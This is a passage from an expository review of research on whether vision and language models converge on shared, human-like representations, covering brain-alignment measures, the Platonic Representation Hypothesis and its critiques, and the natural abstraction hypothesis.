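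Another problem is that networks with different designs, training data and objectives can get almost the same score. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) found this in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, when they compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. In almost all brain regions, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so the regression test had little room left to distinguish them.

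Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Activity in one brain region predicts activity in some regions better than in others, and this pattern is similar across people. A network layer that resembles a region should reproduce that region's pattern, but even top-ranked networks often failed to. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, likewise found that trained and untrained networks sometimes predicted brain activity equally well but captured different parts of it.

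Small differences in neural fit are therefore weak evidence that one network's vision is more human-like than another's. There is better evidence that neural fit levels off with scale than that it declines, because the levelling-off appeared when researchers controlled the training.

### Training on human importance maps

Fel and colleagues tried to make networks more human-like by using the ClickMe maps in training. Their method, the neural harmonizer, minimizes

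classification loss + λ₁ × map mismatch + λ₂ × sum of squared weights.

Harmonization measures the mismatch between a network's importance map and the human map by shrinking both to several resolutions, putting them on a common scale, and comparing only the regions of above-average importance. The harmonized versions of four networks were more accurate than the ordinary versions and matched the human maps better.

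The networks were trained on the maps, so it is unsurprising that they match them more closely. The recordings from IT are a more independent test. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues harmonized six networks, which then predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best of the other networks did. A large network can thus become a better model of IT without losing capacity if its training includes information about what people find important. The small number of scenes limits how far this result generalizes.

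### Seeing an image at several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, changed the network's input. They studied adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that a person barely notices but that make a network give the wrong answer. People see an object through constant small eye movements and with varying blur, whereas a classifier usually receives one sharp image.

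To imitate this, they made four versions of each 32 × 32 image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. They added noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour, and trained a network on all four versions at once. They also combined predictions from several of its layers so that no single overconfident layer could determine the answer.

The network, which had not trained on attacked images, correctly classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The random noise and the method of combining layers can interfere with standard attacks, so an attack designed for this defence might succeed more often.

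The changes that still fooled the network often showed people recognizable features of the wrong class. This suggests that the network had learned features closer to human ones, but part of the effect comes from the form of the attack. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan built attacks as sums of coarse and fine patterns, the changes looked meaningful even when the target was CLIP, a network trained on images and captions without their method.

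### Scarcity or particular constraints

Gokce and Schrimpf found that small networks trained on little data matched primates' higher visual areas poorly, which is evidence against the idea that scarcity in general makes vision human-like. However, convolutional networks such as ResNets had a relatively good neural fit even before training, because they apply the same local filters across an image. This advantage mattered most when data were scarce and mostly disappeared with more training.

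The type of data also matters when the amount stays the same. Raugel and colleagues trained the same network on 10 million images of everyday scenes, satellite views or cells. The version trained on everyday scenes matched the brain best.

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred images to mimic a limit of human vision, then gave them to an already trained version of CLIP without changing its parameters. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the gap to the agreement between people. It also relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do. Blurring the images beyond a certain point made its errors less human-like again.

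Blurring can also raise error consistency by bringing a network's accuracy closer to that of people. But the best amount of blur roughly matched the detail people can see in a brief glance, which supports the explanation that blurring helps by removing detail people could not see. The people in this benchmark saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. With more time, people can make out finer detail, so less blur would probably match them best.

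These results favour particular constraints over limiting resources in general. Linsley, Feng and Serre draw a similar conclusion. They propose training networks on moving, three-dimensional scenes that resemble an infant's experience, rather than making the networks smaller, and they expect this training to require far more compute than earlier attempts used.

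## Do growing models converge on shared concepts, and on ours?

Models could become more alike as they grow without becoming more like people. A model that agrees with people about ordinary photographs and sentences might still disagree with them about an input optimized to get an extreme response from it. Agreement between models, agreement with people, and agreement on such optimized inputs therefore each need separate evidence.

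### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. A photograph and a sentence about the same scene are like two shadows of one object, so a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text could end up with similar representations of the scene.

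One reason to expect growing models to converge is that larger models learn to do more tasks. A network that only has to tell ripe bananas from unripe ones could do so by representing only colour. If it also has to name fruits and estimate their weight, it must represent shape and size as well, and fewer representations work for all three tasks. Large datasets have a similar effect, because predicting varied text or images amounts to solving many tasks.

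Capacity is another reason networks converge as they grow. If there is a best representation for the training data, small networks may be unable to express it and instead learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to reach it, and so to have similar representations.

A large network could still fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues expect simplicity bias to narrow these options, especially in larger networks. But networks can also converge on a simple solution that people would reject. When a digit and a photograph each revealed the label, four standard image networks all relied on the digit.

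Huh and colleagues also derive convergence for an idealized world. They consider contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under suitable conditions, the best such network gives two observations a and b a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose that a and b each make up 1% of all observations. If they were unrelated, they would form 0.01% of nearby pairs. If they form 0.1%, the similarity is ln 10, or 2.3.

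In the idealized world, each event produces one photograph and one sentence, and no two events share a photograph or a sentence. The probabilities are then the same for photographs and sentences, and so are the similarities. The derivation does not hold exactly for real data, because real captions leave out most of a scene and no photograph can fully convey a belief in free speech.

The result roughly holds for colours, and for people as well as models. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in CIFAR-10 photographs and, separately, by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements resembled the one people perceive.

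### Counting shared neighbours

To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues used images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they listed the k other images that the vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the k other captions that the language model represents most similarly. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of entries that the two lists have in common.

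Suppose k is 1 and a vision model places four things along a line, with a dog at 0, a wolf at 1, a bone at 5 and a stick at 6. A language model places the dog at 0, the wolf at −2, the bone at 1 and the stick at 4, because texts often mention dogs and bones together.

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Bone | 0 |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog | 1 |
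| Bone | Stick | Dog | 0 |
| Stick | Bone | Bone | 1 |

The score is 2/4, or 0.5. For n items, unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1/3 here. The score ignores distances. If the vision model moved the bone and the stick to 50 and 51, every nearest neighbour would stay the same.

Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among the vision models, CLIP, which trains on images and captions together, was the most similar to the language models, but less so after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels alone. This fits the idea that a narrower task allows more kinds of representation. Longer captions also increased the similarity, presumably because they described more of the image. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more standard tasks had representations more similar to each other.

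However, the score between vision and language models rose only to 0.16. With ten neighbours per item, the setting used in a later repetition of the experiment, a score of 0.16 means that the two models share an average of 1.6 neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 image–caption pairs, so the agreement is real, but more than eight neighbours in ten still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this gap is noise or a major difference.

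They compared existing models that differed in parameters, data and training compute all at once, so the results do not show which of these budgets matters. The effect of scarcity is also disputed. Huh and colleagues suggest that limits on energy and compute could favour efficient, task-specific shortcuts that may differ between systems. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that energy limits could instead help networks converge, by suppressing unnecessary activity and leaving simple features that work for many tasks.

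### Correcting for the size of the models

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. One cause is that they represent each input with a longer vector. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another. The CKA score that unrelated models get by chance grows roughly in proportion to vector length divided by the number of inputs.

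The other cause is that larger models have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A pair of models with 12 and 24 layers allows 288 comparisons, while a pair with 40 and 80 allows 3,200. The best of 3,200 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 288.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and recalculated the best match many times. They then found a threshold τ that unrelated models would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

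(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. If a small pair of models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, the result is 0.125. A larger pair that scores 0.44 with a threshold of 0.36 also gets 0.125, so the apparent gain disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the pairs increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods instead of one overall arrangement. However, the overall trend became much weaker without clearly vanishing.

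*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) has since questioned whether the difference is between local and global structure. It compared models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. More capable models shared more of these links, even after calibration, but agreed much less when the links also had to have similar lengths. On this account, models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but still differ in the distances between them.

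Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to these studies in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the local measurement.

Their main objection is that the calibration can remove a global trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's best layer scores 0.40 and no layer would score above 0.10 by chance. Its calibrated score is 0.33. A larger model's best layer scores 0.50. That layer would also score 0.10 by chance, but another layer would score 0.40. Because the shuffled comparison takes the best match over all layers, the threshold becomes 0.40 and the calibrated score falls to 0.17. If the threshold came from the best layer alone, the calibrated score would have risen to 0.44.

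For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this type of calibration changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its direction when Shi and colleagues instead calibrated a fixed layer, either in the middle of the model or at its end. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Shi and colleagues also examine a challenge to the neighbour scores. They report that *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement collapses on larger sets of images unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. They attribute this at least partly to a change of scale. The ten images closest to a picture of a dog may be other animals in a set of a thousand, but in a set of a million they may all be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and a caption has too little detail to pick out the same ten. Vision and language models may therefore share broad groupings but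 differ on finer ones.

### What the models agree about

Finding that two models have similar internal states does not show what those states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with an old problem from philosophy. If a horse in poor light causes the same internal state as a dog, the state might represent dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Two models could share this state, and measuring their similarity would not settle which it represents. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To find out what a state represents, researchers would have to study how the rest of the network uses it.

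The models all learn from human choices as well as from reality, since people took the photographs, chose what to put in them and wrote the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models imitate people's compressed picture of the world, as it appears in their writing, rather than the physical world directly. *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* similarly claims that current AI systems in general converge on the world at a human scale, filtered through human instruments and theories. Huh and colleagues themselves add that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could favour human-like designs even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

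If this is right, agreement between models is weaker evidence that any intelligent system would form the same concepts. The common source is still a reason to expect models to agree with people, but it does not guarantee a close match, since comparisons of models with readers, brains and neurons have given mixed results.

### Natural abstractions

Most details of a physical system don't affect things far away from it, so a short summary can contain nearly everything needed to predict its distant effects. For a gear in a machine, the summary may be just its angle of rotation. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and many other kinds of mind, including neural networks, would learn roughly the same ones.

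Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept must be a function of another's. Take two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium, and let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in each. Two agents make the same predictions about both regions, but each may use a different hidden variable to explain why the regions are related. One agent uses the temperature, Λ. It approximately satisfies two conditions:

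P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ),

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

The first means that once an agent knows the temperature, one region gives it no further information about the other. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, so the second means that the agent can work out the temperature from either region alone.

Any hidden variable the other agent uses must account for everything the two regions have in common. That includes the temperature, which can be inferred from either region alone, so the other agent's variable must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Among summaries that explain the link between the regions, only those that can be inferred from either region alone are guaranteed to be determined by the other agent's variable.

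The theorem allows both agents unlimited compute, but it does not guarantee that they share a concept. The other agent could use X₁ itself, the complete list of molecules in the first region, as its hidden variable, and the proof relies on this possibility. The list determines the temperature, but an agent that reasoned with the list might never calculate or need the temperature. As a claim that real systems will use temperature, the hypothesis is incomplete without a further reason why they would not work with the list.

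### The argument from limited compute

That reason is efficiency. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis, but according to a reply published with it, reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions. A system can instead work through every low-level detail, which is correct but takes a lot of compute, or use a summary that does not fit the world, which leads to mistakes. Without natural abstractions, a system might need exponentially more compute, for example to simulate the world at the quantum level, or exponentially more training data. Another reply therefore predicts that nearly all highly capable systems will use natural abstractions in practice.

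The argument depends on compute per prediction and memory both being scarce. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black and white squares. The player moves a cursor, can flip the square under it, and scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. A program could list what to do for each colour at each of the 36 positions, a total of 72 cases. If training penalizes long programs, the program may instead use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and need only four cases. Both programs play perfectly, so when memory is plentiful and nothing penalizes length, there is no pressure to form the two concepts.

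The transformers that predicted rule 54 seem to be a real example. With enough compute per prediction, they could apply the exact rule and no longer needed to track gliders, the moving objects that a person would look for. The argument also fits with the capacity argument of Huh and colleagues, who expect larger models to converge. Every predictor with enough compute might find the same eight-bit rule, and they would then agree perfectly with each other without needing gliders.

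Ordinary objects are much harder to simulate than a row of 64 cells. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has around 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but the apple's position and momentum are often enough to predict what it will do. A system would need an enormous amount of extra compute before it could predict such objects without using concepts for them.

But more compute could change a system's concepts long before the system could use simulation instead of concepts. Wentworth expects even unfamiliar AI concepts to be of a kind that people can use, except that an AI running on very large hardware could use brute force to handle abstractions that would not fit in a human brain.

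*What If We Had Bigger Brains?* by Wolfram describes a similar possibility. Wolfram thinks the only general way to predict many systems is to run them step by step, but that every such system also has pockets where a shortcut exists. Brains turn some of these shortcuts into concepts. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while existing neural networks can easily contain millions of clusters of activity that might count as concepts, most of them unnamed. Wolfram asks whether these clusters are useful outside the network or only incidental. A larger mind that could use many more of them would have a more precise model of the world, which might be harder for people to follow.

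### Must the systems also be alike?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that compute is only one of several things two systems must share to form the same abstractions. A system with a black-and-white camera would not form the concept "blue", and a person who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one. A second player of the grid game who scores points for white squares around the rim and black ones in the middle will learn "rim" and "middle" instead of "top half" and "bottom half", even with the same memory limit. If natural abstractions require the same senses, surroundings, limits and goals, the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical systems form the same abstractions.

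Defenders of convergence accept that the surroundings must be similar but reject most of the other proposed conditions for it. People developed concepts of infrared light and radio waves as their abilities grew, even though they cannot see either. A narrow system may use only the abstractions that serve its goal, but a more general one would need nearly all of them. In one reply, both players share the same grid, so each would have to learn the other's regions to predict what the other will do.

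The replies make the hypothesis easier to test because it now predicts that capable, general systems in the same environment should share concepts even when their goals and limits differ. Networks trained on similar human data are therefore a weak test, since they are alike in so many other ways.

### Convergent abstractions and strong optimization

The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, offers a more cautious alternative based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both had to swim fast without wasting energy. But that shape also depends on having a backbone, so squid, which have none, look quite different even though they hunt in the same water. Learners should likewise form similar abstractions when they have similar data and face similar pressures. Their abstractions may diverge if their design, training or pressures change.

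In the essay's main example, an image classifier recognizes apples as people do, but labels an apple a toaster after someone adds faint noise to the picture. Searching for the image that the classifier scores as most apple-like also leads away from what people mean by an apple. Huh and colleagues computed their neighbour scores on natural photographs, where the classifier's concept and the human one overlap, so those scores cannot detect the difference.

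A change in design can bring a network's visual concepts closer to ours. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a network on several resolutions at once, successful attacks often changed images in ways that made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, an attack added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The essay concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on an added constraint as well as the data.

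The essay applies the same reasoning to goodness. A language model's concept of a good action may match people's in very many cases. If developers then train a system to score as highly as possible by that concept, the training may find the remaining differences, much as an attack on a classifier does. The essay leaves open whether goodness is a natural abstraction or only a convergent one. If it is only convergent, success in ordinary cases is weak evidence of success under strong optimization.

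One reply to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* says that the relevant pressures are nearly universal, because every learner has to predict well and use time and space efficiently. If learners had to share more than this, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. Another reply compares the two hypotheses to wings and the physics of flight. Wings evolved repeatedly because physics allows only certain ways of flying, so agreement between learners and structure in the world may be two aspects of the same phenomenon.

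Nearly all learners have limited time and space, which gives them a reason to use compact abstractions. But these limits vary in size, and a learner with a million times the budget of another may not use the same abstractions. In the rule 54 experiment, every model had limited compute, yet those with small and large budgets seem to have found different solutions.

### Human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that much of what is distinctive about human thought comes from three limits. A person has one lifetime to learn, one brain with fixed processing power, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. Machines can have far more data and compute, and one system can pass what it has learned directly to another.

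People live for less than a million hours, so they have to learn from few examples. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens. Speaking that many words at a normal rate would take more than 5,000 years. People can learn from so much less only because they start with strong inductive biases, which are assumptions that favour some conclusions before there is any evidence.

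An agent with limited computation has to break problems into parts. To solve a Rubik's cube, people first complete one side or reach some other subgoal, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorized sequences of moves. The fastest solvers' methods take around 50 moves. Computer calculations have shown that 20 are always enough, but Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic lookup table without much structure. The human method takes more moves but fits in a short booklet. A system that can plan all the way to the end of a game needs no subgoals, and expert Go players have found some moves by AI systems alien because they could not identify a goal behind them.

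People need language and teaching because their communication is limited. A person can pass on only concepts that can be put into words, whereas one machine can send another its weights or its experience directly. Griffiths concludes that AI systems without these limits may lack the traits people associate with human intelligence, although they could be just as intelligent. Systems under the same limits, such as those that must adapt to a new user after a few interactions, should be more similar to people.

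Human limits can also affect a machine indirectly, through its training data. A language model has far more data and compute than a person, but it learns from text whose writers planned with subgoals and chose words that others would understand. It can therefore learn concepts that it would not have had to form under its own data and compute limits. AlphaZero trained without human games, so it could not learn such concepts from them.
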